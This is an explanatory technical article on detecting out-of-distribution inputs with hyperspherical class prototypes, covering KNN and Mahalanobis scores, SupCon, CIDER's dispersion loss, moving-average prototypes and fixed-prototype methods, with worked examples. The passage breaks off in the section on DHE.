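# Separating class prototypes on a hypersphere to detect out-of-distribution inputs

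## Detecting unfamiliar inputs by their distance from known classes

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that don't belong to any class in a model's training data. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs will label a photograph of a fox "cat" or "dog", often with high confidence, when the useful output would be "neither". *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a food classifier, which should reject a user's selfie instead of labelling it as a dish, and a self-driving system, which should hand control to the driver when it meets a scene unlike anything in its training.

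Inputs from the known classes are in-distribution (ID). *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a shared benchmark for the field, formally defines one distribution as out-of-distribution (OOD) relative to another if practically all of its probability falls in a region where the other has practically none. In image classification, the label determines whether an input is ID or OOD. If the known classes include dogs but not foxes, a blurred photo of a dog is ID and a sharp photo of a fox is OOD.

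Most detectors consist of a score and a threshold. The score $S(x)$ is higher for more familiar inputs, and the detector accepts $x$ if $S(x) \geq \lambda$. Practitioners usually set $\lambda$ so that 95% of ID inputs pass, which requires no knowledge of the unfamiliar inputs. An obvious score is the classifier's confidence, the largest of the class probabilities it outputs. But Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, point out that confidence grows with distance from the boundary between classes, so an input can lie far from all the training data and still get a confident label. They instead score an input by its distance from the training data in the network's internal feature space.

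### AUROC and FPR95

Papers often report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC is the probability that a random ID input scores as more familiar than a random OOD input, so 50% is chance. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better.

Suppose a detector scores 20 photographs of cats and dogs and four of foxes. Eighteen of the cats and dogs score above 0.80, and the other two score 0.60 and 0.30. The foxes score 0.70, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.60 accepts 19 of the 20 ID photographs, or 95%. It also accepts one of the four foxes, so FPR95 is 25%. AUROC compares every ID photograph with every fox, which makes 80 pairs. The ID photograph scores higher in 76 of them, so AUROC is 95% even though the detector accepts a quarter of the foxes at the 0.60 threshold.

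The second number is easy to misread because Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class. Their version of the metric is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the example, the detector would have to catch all four foxes and would wrongly reject two of the 20 ID photographs, so the figure would be 10% instead of 25%. AUROC is the same either way.

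### Embeddings and prototypes

A neural classifier first turns an image into a long list of numbers, its feature vector or embedding, and then computes the class from that. For a ResNet-18, a common small image network, the list has 512 entries. Write it as $\phi(x)$. Dividing it by its length,

$$\mathbf{z} = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert \phi(x) \rVert_2},$$

gives a vector of length one, a point on the unit hypersphere. Only direction is left. The natural measure of closeness between two such points is the angle $\theta$ between them, or equivalently its cosine, which is just the dot product $\mathbf{z}^\top \mathbf{z}'$. Straight-line distance carries the same information, because $\lVert \mathbf{z}-\mathbf{z}' \rVert^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta$. Points 60° apart have a cosine of 0.5 and lie exactly 1 unit apart; at 90° the cosine is 0 and the distance about 1.41.

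A class prototype is a unit vector that represents a class, usually the average of the class's embeddings scaled to length one. Two angles describe the layout of the known classes. Dispersion is the typical angle between the prototypes of different classes. Compactness is the typical angle between an embedding and its class's prototype, so a smaller value means a tighter cluster.

### The KNN and Mahalanobis scores

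Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) use a simple distance in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. They store the normalised embedding of every training image and sort these embeddings by distance from the test input's embedding. The KNN score is $-r_k$, where $r_k$ is the distance to the $k$-th nearest. They chose $k$ = 50 for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and $k$ = 200 for CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes.

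The Mahalanobis score, which Lee and colleagues introduced for this purpose, uses class averages. It takes the mean $\hat\mu_c$ of each class's features and one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ for the spread of features around their class means, pooled over all classes. Then

$$S(x) = -\min_c\, (\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\hat\mu_c).$$

The inverse covariance shrinks differences along directions in which features vary a lot and magnifies them along directions in which features vary little. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021) found in *SSD* that the directions of largest variance dominate plain Euclidean distance but are the least useful for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100.

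Using the Mahalanobis formula amounts to assuming that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. Sun and colleagues tested learned embeddings for normality, and the embeddings failed. On the same CIFAR-10 network, KNN had an average FPR95 of 29.15% over five OOD datasets, against 37.94% for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis was better on three of the five datasets but far worse on the other two, both made up of scene photographs.

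### Why direction and not length

The distance between raw embeddings depends on both their directions and their lengths. Two cat embeddings that point in exactly the same direction, one of length 10 and one of length 20, are 10 units apart. A fox embedding of length 2, at a right angle to a cat embedding of length 9, is only 9.2 units from it. Sun and colleagues observed that ID embeddings tend to be longer than OOD ones, so distances between ID points can be large. When they normalised the features of an ImageNet network before applying KNN, FPR95 fell by about 61 percentage points.

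In the later paper *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) also normalise features, but they disagree about why this helps. They tested 44 ImageNet models and found that OOD embeddings are not shorter in general. They attribute the problem to embedding length varying far more, both within and between classes, than the shared-Gaussian assumption allows. In SwinV2-B, short embeddings scored as familiar whether or not the image was ID. Müller and Hein use this to explain why the Mahalanobis detector often misses plain black or single-colour images, which should be easy to detect but produce small activations. Normalising the features first improved Mahalanobis detection consistently across the models. In SwinV2-B, it also roughly halved the mismatch between individual class variances and the shared variance, from 0.26 to 0.12 on the paper's measure. In a vision transformer whose features already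 fitted the assumption, the mismatch stayed at 0.05.

Müller and Hein cite several groups who use the length of a feature vector as the OOD signal, including two who train on normalised features and then score inputs by the length of the unnormalised ones. Discarding length may therefore make detection worse in networks where it separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Still, both scores provide strong evidence for normalising before measuring a distance.

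### SupCon, SSD+ and KNN+

A distance score can only be as good as the embeddings underneath it. Ordinary classifier training, with the cross-entropy loss, rewards correct labels and does not directly reward tight, well-separated clusters. Supervised contrastive loss (SupCon), which Khosla and colleagues proposed in 2020 for classification, acts on the embeddings themselves. Each image in a training batch appears in two randomly altered copies. In the form that Sehwag and colleagues use, copy $i$ contributes

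$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \exp(\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \in A(i)} \exp(\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{u}_a/\tau)},$$

where $\mathbf{u}_i$ is the normalised output for copy $i$, $A(i)$ is the set of all other copies in the batch, and $P(i)$ is the set of those that share its class. The loss is the average of $\ell_i$ over the batch. The loss falls when copies from one class move together (the numerator grows) and when copies from different classes move apart (the denominator shrinks). The constant $\tau$, the temperature, sets how much the closest pairs dominate. No prototypes appear anywhere. Whatever angle opens up between the cat cluster and the dog cluster is a by-product of pushing individual images apart.

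SSD+ trains a network with SupCon, then applies a Mahalanobis score to its normalised features. Sehwag and colleagues fit a single cluster to the whole training set because they found this worked better than one per class. Sun and colleagues describe SSD+ as fitting one Gaussian per class, so the SSD+ in their comparisons may differ slightly from the original. KNN+ also trains with SupCon but uses the KNN score. On CIFAR-10, KNN+ reduced average FPR95 to 11.07%, compared with 16.52% for SSD+ and 29.15% for KNN on the cross-entropy network. The comparison with KNN somewhat favours SupCon, because the SupCon network trained for 500 epochs and the cross-entropy network for 100.

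In KNN+, the SupCon loss acts on the 128-number output of a small extra network, the projection head, but the detector measures distance in the 512-number layer before it, because Sun and colleagues found that detection works better there. The sphere that training shapes is therefore related to, but different from, the one used for scoring, which complicates any explanation of KNN+ based on angles.

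### Near-OOD and far-OOD

A cat-and-dog classifier has more trouble recognizing a fox as unfamiliar than a photograph of a house number. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) uses Winkens and colleagues' (2020) distinction between near-OOD inputs, which resemble the known classes, and far-OOD inputs, which clearly do not. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, whose classes include mammals, trees and vehicles, the ten animal and vehicle classes of CIFAR-10 are near-OOD, while the house-number digits of the SVHN dataset are far-OOD. Sehwag and colleagues' results for SSD+ show how much this difference matters.

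| Training classes (ID) | Unfamiliar inputs (OOD) | Kind | AUROC of SSD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | near | 93.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | far | 99.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | near | 78.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | far | 98.2% |

The 78.3% came from the softmax confidence of a small classifier trained on the SupCon features, not from a distance score. The Mahalanobis score reached only 72.1% on the same pair. Fort and colleagues got 96% on that pair with a Mahalanobis score, using a vision transformer pre-trained on a far larger image collection. They also tried the task by eye and estimated human performance at 96%, though their version was easier for people because it had only ten classes to remember.

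There is no single rule for separating near-OOD from far-OOD datasets. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues group datasets by content, with other object photographs as near and digits, textures and scenes as far. ImageNet has a thousand varied classes and no such obvious dividing line, so there they group datasets by how hard they are for existing detectors to identify. The finding that near-OOD is harder is therefore partly true by construction on ImageNet. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) uses a third criterion, also from Winkens and colleagues, which is the average probability that an ensemble of classifiers assigns to each known class on OOD inputs. It labels some dataset pairs "near & far" because they fall on both sides of its cut-off.

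### The argument for spreading the prototypes

SSD+ and KNN+ use a loss designed for classification. Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that such a loss leaves the known classes too close together for detection. They measured separability, meaning how much farther OOD inputs lie from their nearest prototype than ID inputs do. For a SupCon network trained on CIFAR-10, separability averaged 29.86° over five OOD datasets, with 37.70° for SVHN but only 23.90° for CIFAR-100. Their method, CIDER, adds a training term that pushes prototypes apart. *Contrastive Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pretrained Transformers* (2021) earlier made a similar case for text classifiers, that greater differences between training classes make unknown classes easier to tell apart.

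Spelled out, the reasoning has four steps.

1. The embeddings of OOD inputs lie between the clusters of known classes. A fox shares features with cats and with dogs, so its embedding lands somewhere between the two. This is an empirical assumption.
2. Wider angles between prototypes leave wider gaps between clusters. This is geometry, provided that the clusters do not spread out at the same time. If cats and dogs each reach 35° from their prototypes, the clusters overlap when the prototypes are 60° apart, and a 20° gap opens between them at 90°.
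3. An input in the gap is then farther from every prototype. For an input exactly halfway between two prototypes this is geometry again: the fox goes from 30° away from both to 45°. That the fox stays near the halfway point is an assumption.
4. A distance score therefore detects the input better. With a threshold at 35°, the detector accepts the fox in the first layout and rejects it in the second. This follows from the earlier steps if unseen cats and dogs stay as close to their prototypes as before, which is an empirical matter.

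The argument depends mostly on its first step, which Ming and colleagues assert more than they test. That step also departs from the usual premise of distance-based detection, that OOD inputs lie far from ID data. Sun and colleagues make a third assumption in their theoretical analysis, that OOD embeddings are equally likely anywhere outside the dense ID regions. Some evidence suggests the first step is wrong for near-OOD inputs. Fort and colleagues plotted the embeddings of a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and found that automobiles, an OOD class from CIFAR-10, overlapped with the clusters for sunflowers and turtles. The overlap could be an artifact of plotting a high-dimensional space in two dimensions, but the automobiles also had low Mahalanobis scores.

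Spacing the prototypes farther apart does not help detect an unfamiliar input whose embedding falls inside a known cluster. If a fox is embedded 10° from the dog prototype, moving the cat prototype does not change that angle.

The third step has a less obvious weakness. Spreading the prototypes means training a different network, which computes a new embedding for the fox. The loss includes no foxes, so it doesn't keep the fox at the midpoint as cats and dogs move apart. The features that separate cats from dogs might also move the fox along with one of them, and a fox that was ambiguous before could then look like a fairly ordinary dog. This risk is greatest for near-OOD inputs, which share the most features with the known classes and are the inputs that the picture of a gap between cat and dog was meant to explain.

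## How a dispersion loss spreads the prototypes during training

Ming and colleagues presented CIDER ("compactness and dispersion regularized" learning) at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2023. It trains a network with two losses, one that gathers each class's embeddings around the class prototype and one that pushes the prototypes apart. Only the training is new, since CIDER scores test inputs with the KNN score, as KNN+ does.

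One training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of 512 labelled images and make two randomly altered copies of each, 1,024 copies in all.
2. Pass each copy through the encoder, a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 or the larger ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100, to get its feature vector.
3. Pass the feature vector through a two-layer projection head that outputs 128 numbers, and divide the output by its length to get the embedding $\mathbf{z}$.
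4. Move the prototype of the copy's class slightly towards $\mathbf{z}$.
5. Compute the compactness loss from the embeddings and prototypes, and the dispersion loss from the prototypes alone.
6. Adjust the weights of the encoder and the projection head by gradient descent to reduce the combined loss.

Like KNN+, CIDER measures test-time distances using the encoder's feature vectors rather than the projection head's output. Lu, Gong and colleagues (2024) call this procedure standard in *Learning with Mixture of Prototypes for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

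### The von Mises-Fisher model and the compactness loss

The compactness loss comes from a probability model. The von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution is the counterpart of a round Gaussian on a sphere. For class $c$, its density at a unit vector $\mathbf{z}$ is

$$p_d(\mathbf{z};\boldsymbol\mu_c,\kappa) = Z_d(\kappa)\,\exp(\kappa\,\boldsymbol\mu_c^\top\mathbf{z}).$$

Here $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ is the class prototype, $d$ is the number of dimensions, and $Z_d(\kappa)$ is the constant that makes the density integrate to one. The density depends on $\mathbf{z}$ only through its cosine with the prototype. The concentration $\kappa$ sets how quickly the density falls as the angle between them grows. At $\kappa = 0$ the points cover the sphere evenly, and at large $\kappa$ they cluster around $\boldsymbol\mu_c$.

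Suppose that all $C$ classes are equally common and share one value of $\kappa$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $\mathbf{z}$ belongs to class $c$ is then the density for class $c$ divided by the sum of the densities for all classes. The factor $Z_d(\kappa)$ appears in every term and cancels, which leaves

$$P(y=c\mid\mathbf{z}) = \frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{e^{s_1/\tau}+\dots+e^{s_C/\tau}}, \qquad \tau = \frac{1}{\kappa},$$

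where $s_j$ is the cosine between $\mathbf{z}$ and the prototype of class $j$. So the temperature $\tau$ is the inverse of the concentration. Maximum-likelihood training looks for network weights that make the product of these probabilities, over all training samples and their correct classes, as large as possible. Taking the negative logarithm and averaging over $N$ samples turns that into a loss to minimise:

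$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathbf{z}_i^\top\boldsymbol\mu_{c(i)}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{C}\exp(\mathbf{z}_i^\top\boldsymbol\mu_j/\tau)},$$

where $c(i)$ is the class of sample $i$. This is the familiar cross-entropy loss, except that the embeddings and class vectors all have length one and the class vectors come from averaging embeddings.

The name "compactness loss" describes only half of what it does. The numerator pulls an embedding towards its own prototype, and the denominator pushes it away from the others. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2025), in *SpHOR*, a method for recognising unknown classes, use the same loss and derive its gradient. For a sample of class $c$, gradient descent moves the embedding in the direction

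$$\frac{1}{\tau}\Big[(1-P_c)\,\boldsymbol\mu_c - \sum_{j\neq c}P_j\,\boldsymbol\mu_j\Big],$$

where $P_j$ is the probability that the model assigns to class $j$. Take a cat image whose embedding has cosine 0.8 with the cat prototype, 0.5 with the dog prototype and 0 with the truck prototype. At $\tau = 0.1$ the three probabilities are about 95.2%, 4.7% and 0.03%. The pull towards cat has strength 0.48, the push away from dog 0.47 and the push away from truck 0.003. Nearly all of the repulsion comes from the most similar wrong class.

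The compactness loss therefore spreads the classes to some extent on its own. If all the prototypes coincided, every class would get probability $1/C$ and the loss would be stuck at $\log C$, which is 4.6 for a hundred classes. Bahavan and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they argue that the loss doesn't guarantee separate prototypes and that a network could minimise it with prototypes that are all highly similar. But the push does fade early. The table gives the compactness and dispersion losses (the formula for the latter is below) for an idealised layout in which every pair of prototypes is the same angle apart and every embedding sits exactly on its prototype, with $\tau = 0.1$.

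| Angle between prototypes | Compactness loss, 10 classes | Compactness loss, 100 classes | Dispersion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 0.059 | 0.51 | 5.0 |
| 75° | 0.005 | 0.058 | 2.6 |
| 90° | 0.0004 | 0.0045 | 0 |

With ten classes, separating the prototypes by more than 75° barely reduces the compactness loss, while the dispersion loss keeps falling at a steady rate. Real embeddings scatter around their prototypes, so in practice the compactness loss keeps pushing the prototypes apart somewhat past 75°.

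The vMF model explains where the loss comes from better than it describes the resulting embeddings, although Ming and colleagues say it gives them a direct geometrical interpretation. Their temperature of $\tau = 0.1$ implies $\kappa = 1/\tau = 10$. In 128 dimensions, almost all of a sphere's surface is close to 90° from any given direction, and samples from a vMF distribution with a concentration of only 10 would still lie about 85° from their prototype on average. Ming and colleagues' trained CIFAR-10 embeddings lie about 21° from theirs, which would require a $\kappa$ of roughly 900. The loss depends only on the ratios between class densities, so training works even though the model with $\kappa = 1/\tau$ is not a fitted description of the clusters.

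### The dispersion loss and the temperature

The second loss contains only prototypes. It is the average of one quantity per class, $D_i$:

$$D_i = \log\left(\frac{\sum_{j\neq i}\exp(\boldsymbol\mu_i^\top\boldsymbol\mu_j/\tau)}{C-1}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}} = \frac{D_1+\dots+D_C}{C}.$$

For each class $i$, take the cosine between its prototype and each of the other $C-1$ prototypes, divide by the temperature, exponentiate, average, and take the logarithm. Then average the results over all classes. The loss falls as the cosines fall, that is, as the angles grow. Training minimises the weighted sum of the two losses,

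$$\lambda_c\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{comp}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}},$$

where $\lambda_c$ sets the weight of the compactness loss relative to the dispersion loss. Ming and colleagues use $\lambda_c = 2$.

The exponential gives the closest pairs the most weight, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how much more they count. At $\tau = 0.1$, a pair of prototypes with cosine 0.5 (60° apart) contributes $e^{5} \approx 148$ to the sum, and a pair with cosine 0 (90° apart) contributes $e^{0} = 1$. At $\tau = 1$, the same two pairs would contribute 1.65 and 1.

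Suppose that CIFAR-10's cat prototype has cosine similarity 0.5 with the dog prototype and 0 with each of the other eight. At $\tau = 0.1$, the exponential terms in the cat's part of the loss add up to about 156. The dog's term is $e^{0.5/0.1} \approx 148$, so the dog accounts for 95% of the push on the cat prototype. At $\tau = 1$ it would account for 17%. The share also depends on the number of classes. With a hundred classes and the other 98 at cosine 0, the dog's share at $\tau = 0.1$ is 60%.

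Under the dispersion loss, a class can't make up for one close neighbour by being very far from another, as it could if the loss were a plain average of the cosines. If the cat prototype had just two neighbours, one at cosine 0.5 and one at −0.5, the average would be 0, the same as for two neighbours at right angles. The dispersion loss at $\tau = 0.1$ is 4.3 for the uneven layout and 0 for the right-angled one.

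The dispersion loss pushes hardest on the prototypes that are closest together, where more separation should help detection most. If out-of-distribution images of foxes land between the cat and dog prototypes, then the angle between those two prototypes matters for detecting them, and the angle between cat and truck hardly does. But the cat and dog prototypes are also close because cats and dogs look alike, so the loss pushes hardest on the pairs of classes that share the most visual features.

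### Moving-average prototypes

Both losses need up-to-date prototypes. The obvious way to get them is to average the embeddings of all training images in a class, but the network changes at every step, so all 50,000 CIFAR training images would have to go through it again each time. Ming and colleagues use an exponential moving average instead. When an embedding $\mathbf{z}$ of class $c$ arrives, the prototype becomes

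$$\boldsymbol\mu_c \leftarrow \frac{\alpha\,\boldsymbol\mu_c + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{z}}{\lVert\alpha\,\boldsymbol\mu_c + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{z}\rVert_2}.$$

The update factor $\alpha$ is the weight on the old prototype. Dividing by the norm puts the result back on the sphere. If a cat embedding lies 40° from the cat prototype, the update moves the prototype by about 2° at $\alpha = 0.95$ and by 20°, halfway, at $\alpha = 0.5$.

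Each batch almost entirely replaces the prototypes, because Ming and colleagues' pseudocode applies the update once for every copy in the batch. With ten classes, a batch of 1,024 copies holds about 102 of each class. After 102 updates at $\alpha = 0.95$, the prototype from before the batch contributes about 1% of the new one. With a hundred classes, there are about ten copies of each, and after ten updates at $\alpha = 0.5$ the old prototype contributes about 0.1%. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the last two copies of a class make up about three quarters of its prototype.

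Lu and colleagues use a slower moving average in PALM, their extension of CIDER. They update the prototypes once per batch, with $\alpha = 0.999$, to avoid poor solutions that they say could arise when prototypes fluctuate during training. *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) also keeps the moving average and says this "gradient-free" update keeps training stable. Ming and colleagues also tried learning the prototypes by gradient descent, but the results on CIFAR-10 were worse and less consistent.

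### How the dispersion loss reaches the encoder

Ming and colleagues remark that the prototypes are not learnable parameters, so the gradients of the dispersion loss have "no direct impact" on their updates. This is puzzling at first, because the dispersion loss depends only on the prototypes. If the software treated them as fixed numbers in step 6, the loss would have zero gradient with respect to every network weight and so would not affect training. Yet adding it clearly changed detection results in the paper's ablation.

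Ming and colleagues don't explain how the dispersion loss affects the encoder, but the order of the training steps makes one path possible. Step 4 updates the prototypes with the current batch's embeddings, before step 5 computes the losses. Each new prototype therefore depends partly on embeddings the network has just produced, and the gradient can flow back through that moving average into the encoder. Lu and colleagues describe the prototype-level loss in PALM this way, writing that it mainly regularises the sample embeddings through their connection to the prototypes, because a moving average updates the prototypes.

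The chain rule shows what the term then does to a single embedding. Write $w_{ij}$ for the share of neighbour $j$ in class $i$'s part of the loss, such as the dog's 95% in the cat's part above. The gradient of the dispersion loss with respect to the cat prototype $\boldsymbol\mu_c$ is

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}}{\partial\boldsymbol\mu_c} = \frac{1}{C\tau}\sum_{j\neq c}(w_{cj}+w_{jc})\,\boldsymbol\mu_j,$$

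which points towards the cat's nearest neighbours. Let $\mathbf{m} = \alpha\boldsymbol\mu_c + (1-\alpha)\mathbf{z}$ be the average before rescaling. The updated prototype responds to a change in $\mathbf{z}$ as

$$\frac{\partial\boldsymbol\mu_c^{\text{new}}}{\partial\mathbf{z}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{\lVert\mathbf{m}\rVert}\left(\mathbf{I} - \boldsymbol\mu_c^{\text{new}}\boldsymbol\mu_c^{\text{new}\top}\right),$$

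where the matrix in brackets removes any movement off the sphere's surface. Gradient descent goes against the combined gradient, so it moves the cat embedding along the sphere and away from the dog prototype. The encoder's weights change to produce that movement. In the next batch, cat images land slightly farther from dogs and the moving average follows them.

The prototypes spread because the embeddings of the training images do. The loss pushes each embedding in proportion to its share of the new prototype, so in any one step on CIFAR-100, most of the push falls on the last one or two image copies in each class. The random order of the images should even this out over 500 epochs, or about 49,000 steps. In PALM, the whole batch enters the prototype with a factor of 0.001, so each embedding's share is far smaller and the push on it should be much weaker.

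### Settings and sensitivity

Ming and colleagues took the learning rate, batch size, temperature and training length from SSD+, so these don't favour CIDER over SSD+. They varied most of the settings one at a time, mainly on CIFAR-100.

| Setting | Value | Effect of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness weight $\lambda_c$ | 2 | Fairly stable from 0.5 to 2, best between 1 and 2 |
| Update factor $\alpha$ | 0.95 on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 | Competitive over a wide range; on CIFAR-10, 0.95 to 0.99 works best |
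| Temperature $\tau$ | 0.1 | Relatively small values work better |
| Batch size | 512 | Better than SupCon at every size tried |
| Initial learning rate | 0.5, falling on a cosine schedule | 0.1 is clearly worse |
| Training length | 500 epochs | No test reported |
| Neighbour $k$ in the KNN score | 100 on CIFAR-10, 300 on CIFAR-100 | Similar from 10 to 500 |
| Encoder | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 | Same trend with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 |

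They chose $\lambda_c = 2$ so that the two terms would have similar values at the start of training. This holds for CIFAR-100 if the untrained network maps all images to nearly the same direction. The cosines between prototypes are then close to 1, which makes the dispersion loss about 10, and twice the compactness loss is $2\log 100 \approx 9.2$. For CIFAR-10, twice the compactness loss would be only 4.6, so the same weight gives dispersion relatively more influence at the start.

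Ming and colleagues compared values of $\alpha$ on CIFAR-100 by average FPR95 on five OOD test datasets. The best value, $\alpha = 0.5$, gave 46.89%, which is also their main CIFAR-100 result on the same datasets. Some of CIDER's reported advantage may therefore come from tuning $\alpha$ on the test data, although they found other values competitive too.

Results also vary between runs. Over three CIFAR-100 runs, the average FPR95 was 46.45% with a standard deviation of 2.01 points. On iSUN, a dataset of scene photographs, the standard deviation was 8.48 points. Lu and colleagues report 40.85% for CIDER with the same encoder, five datasets and $k$. Their figure for iSUN is 45.97%, compared with 71.68% in Ming and colleagues' main experiment. A difference of a few points between CIDER and a rival on CIFAR-100 may therefore be weak evidence that one method is better.

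All five datasets contain house numbers, textures or scenes, which Zhang and colleagues treat as far-OOD for CIFAR. The sensitivity tests therefore show which settings suit far-OOD detection. The best temperature or loss weight could differ for near-OOD detection, such as telling foxes from dogs.

### Sample-to-sample uniformity and learned proxies

CIDER resembles several earlier losses. In 2020, Wang and Isola analysed contrastive training through two properties, alignment and uniformity. Alignment means that embeddings that should match, such as those of two altered copies of one image, lie close together. Uniformity means that the embeddings as a whole spread evenly over the sphere. Ming and colleagues stress that Wang and Isola's uniformity loss works without labels, on random pairs of individual images, while their own dispersion loss works on pairs of prototypes.

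A loss on random pairs pushes two cat images apart as strongly as it pushes a cat and a dog apart, if the angle is the same. At its minimum, this loss would spread the training images evenly over the sphere, leaving no gaps where an out-of-distribution image, such as a fox, could be detected. The dispersion loss has no term for the distance between two cat images, so it can spread ten class prototypes widely while the clusters around them stay tight and most of the sphere stays empty.

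SupCon uses labels but compares samples with one another, which takes about a million ordered pairs for a batch of 1,024 copies. On CIFAR-100, CIDER compares each copy with 100 prototypes and the prototypes with one another, for a total of about 112,000 comparisons. Ming and colleagues suggest that using prototypes makes CIDER less dependent on batch size, because a prototype summarises its class even when the batch contains few examples of it.

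ProxyAnchor, which Kim and colleagues introduced in 2020 to learn image similarity, also compares samples with one vector per class, called a proxy. Gradient descent moves its proxies from random starting positions, and no explicit term pushes them apart. On CIFAR-10, Ming and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 34.00% for ProxyAnchor and 12.95% for CIDER, with nearly equal classification accuracy. They attribute the 21-point gap to explicit dispersion.

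The SupCon methods SSD+ and KNN+ also have no dispersion term, yet in the same paper they reached 14.56% and 13.66% on the same datasets, within two points of CIDER. Most of ProxyAnchor's deficit must therefore come from something other than the missing dispersion term, perhaps the form of its loss or the way it learns its proxies. An experiment to isolate the effect of dispersion would have to remove only $\mathcal{L}_{\text{dis}}$ and keep the rest of CIDER fixed.

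## Prototypes fixed in advance, learned by gradient, or several to a class

CIDER gives each class one prototype and sets it to a moving average of the class's embeddings. Other methods fix the prototypes before training, learn them by gradient descent, or give each class several. These choices affect how far apart the prototypes end up and determine whether a loss that spreads them acts directly on the network.

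### Prototypes placed before training

A prototype computed by averaging embeddings moves whenever the network changes, so the network trains towards a shifting target. In *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks*, Mettes, van der Pol and Snoek (2019) avoid this by placing $K$ prototypes $\mathbf{p}_1,\dots,\mathbf{p}_K$ on the sphere before training, without using any images. They then train the network to map each image to its class's prototype.

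Their ideal placement makes the largest cosine between any two prototypes as small as possible. On a circle, the solution is to cut the circle into $K$ equal slices. For higher-dimensional spheres there is no general recipe, so they use gradient descent to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{HP}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max_{j\neq i}\,\mathbf{p}_i^\top\mathbf{p}_j,$$

which is the average cosine between a prototype and its nearest neighbour. After each step they rescale the prototypes to length one. The network then trains on the loss

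$$\mathcal{L}_c = \sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-\cos\theta_i)^2,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the angle between the output for image $i$ and the prototype of its class.

This loss has no term for the other classes. If the prototypes were moving averages, the network could reach zero loss by mapping every image to one point, because the prototypes would move there too. Fixed prototypes prevent this. The slope of the loss with respect to the angle, $2(1-\cos\theta)\sin\theta$, shrinks quickly as an embedding approaches its prototype, from 0.87 at 60° to 0.04 at 20°. The loss therefore does little to tighten clusters that are already good enough for classification, even though tighter clusters would help a distance-based OOD detector.

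Mettes and colleagues compared three sets of fixed prototypes on CIFAR-100, each with 100 output dimensions. The angles below come from their cosine distances.

| Prototypes | Average angle | Closest pair | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised as above | 91° | 87° | 65.0% |
| One coordinate axis per class | 90° | 90° | 62.1% |
| Word embeddings of the class names | 91° | 42° | 57.6% |

The average angle between prototypes hardly distinguishes the three. For 100 vectors it can't get much above 90.6°, and the word embeddings reach that even though their closest pair is only 42° apart. Ming and colleagues' dispersion measure is the same kind of average, so a high value does not show that the closest classes are well separated. The angle between the closest pair doesn't fully explain accuracy either, since it is largest for the axis prototypes, which don't have the best accuracy.

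Mettes and colleagues tested classification and regression, and left open-set learning to future work. *A Coding-Theoretic Analysis of Hyperspherical Prototypical Learning Geometry* (2024) also fixes the prototypes before training, but builds them from binary codes. If each bit of an $n$-bit codeword becomes $\pm 1/\sqrt{n}$, two codewords that differ in $d$ places give prototypes with cosine similarity $1-2d/n$. A code whose words all differ from one another in many places therefore guarantees a large minimum angle between prototypes. These prototypes come close to the best possible separation when the number of dimensions is about half the number of classes.

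Prototypes are hard to place only when there are few dimensions relative to the number of classes. CIDER and its successors use 128 dimensions for at most 100 classes, which leaves room for a simple construction with the widest equal spacing. It gives each of the $K$ classes a unit vector along its own coordinate axis, subtracts $1/K$ from each of those $K$ coordinates in every vector, and rescales each vector to length one. Every pair then has cosine $-1/(K-1)$, which is an angle of 96.4° for ten classes and 90.6° for a hundred.

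### DHE

Zou, Wan and colleagues (2025) apply fixed prototypes to OOD detection with DHE, a four-step method presented in *Provable Discriminative Hyperspherical Embedding for Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

1. Pass the training images through the network and average the embeddings of each class to get initial prototypes.
2. Move the prototypes by gradient descent until they are as far apart as possible.
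3. Freeze them.
4. Train the encoder to map each class to its frozen prototype.

Step 2 minimises what they call the angular spread loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{as}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\exp\!\left(\frac{\big[\boldsymbol\mu_i^\top\boldsymbol\mu_j+\tfrac{1}{K-1}\big]^2}{t}\right).$$

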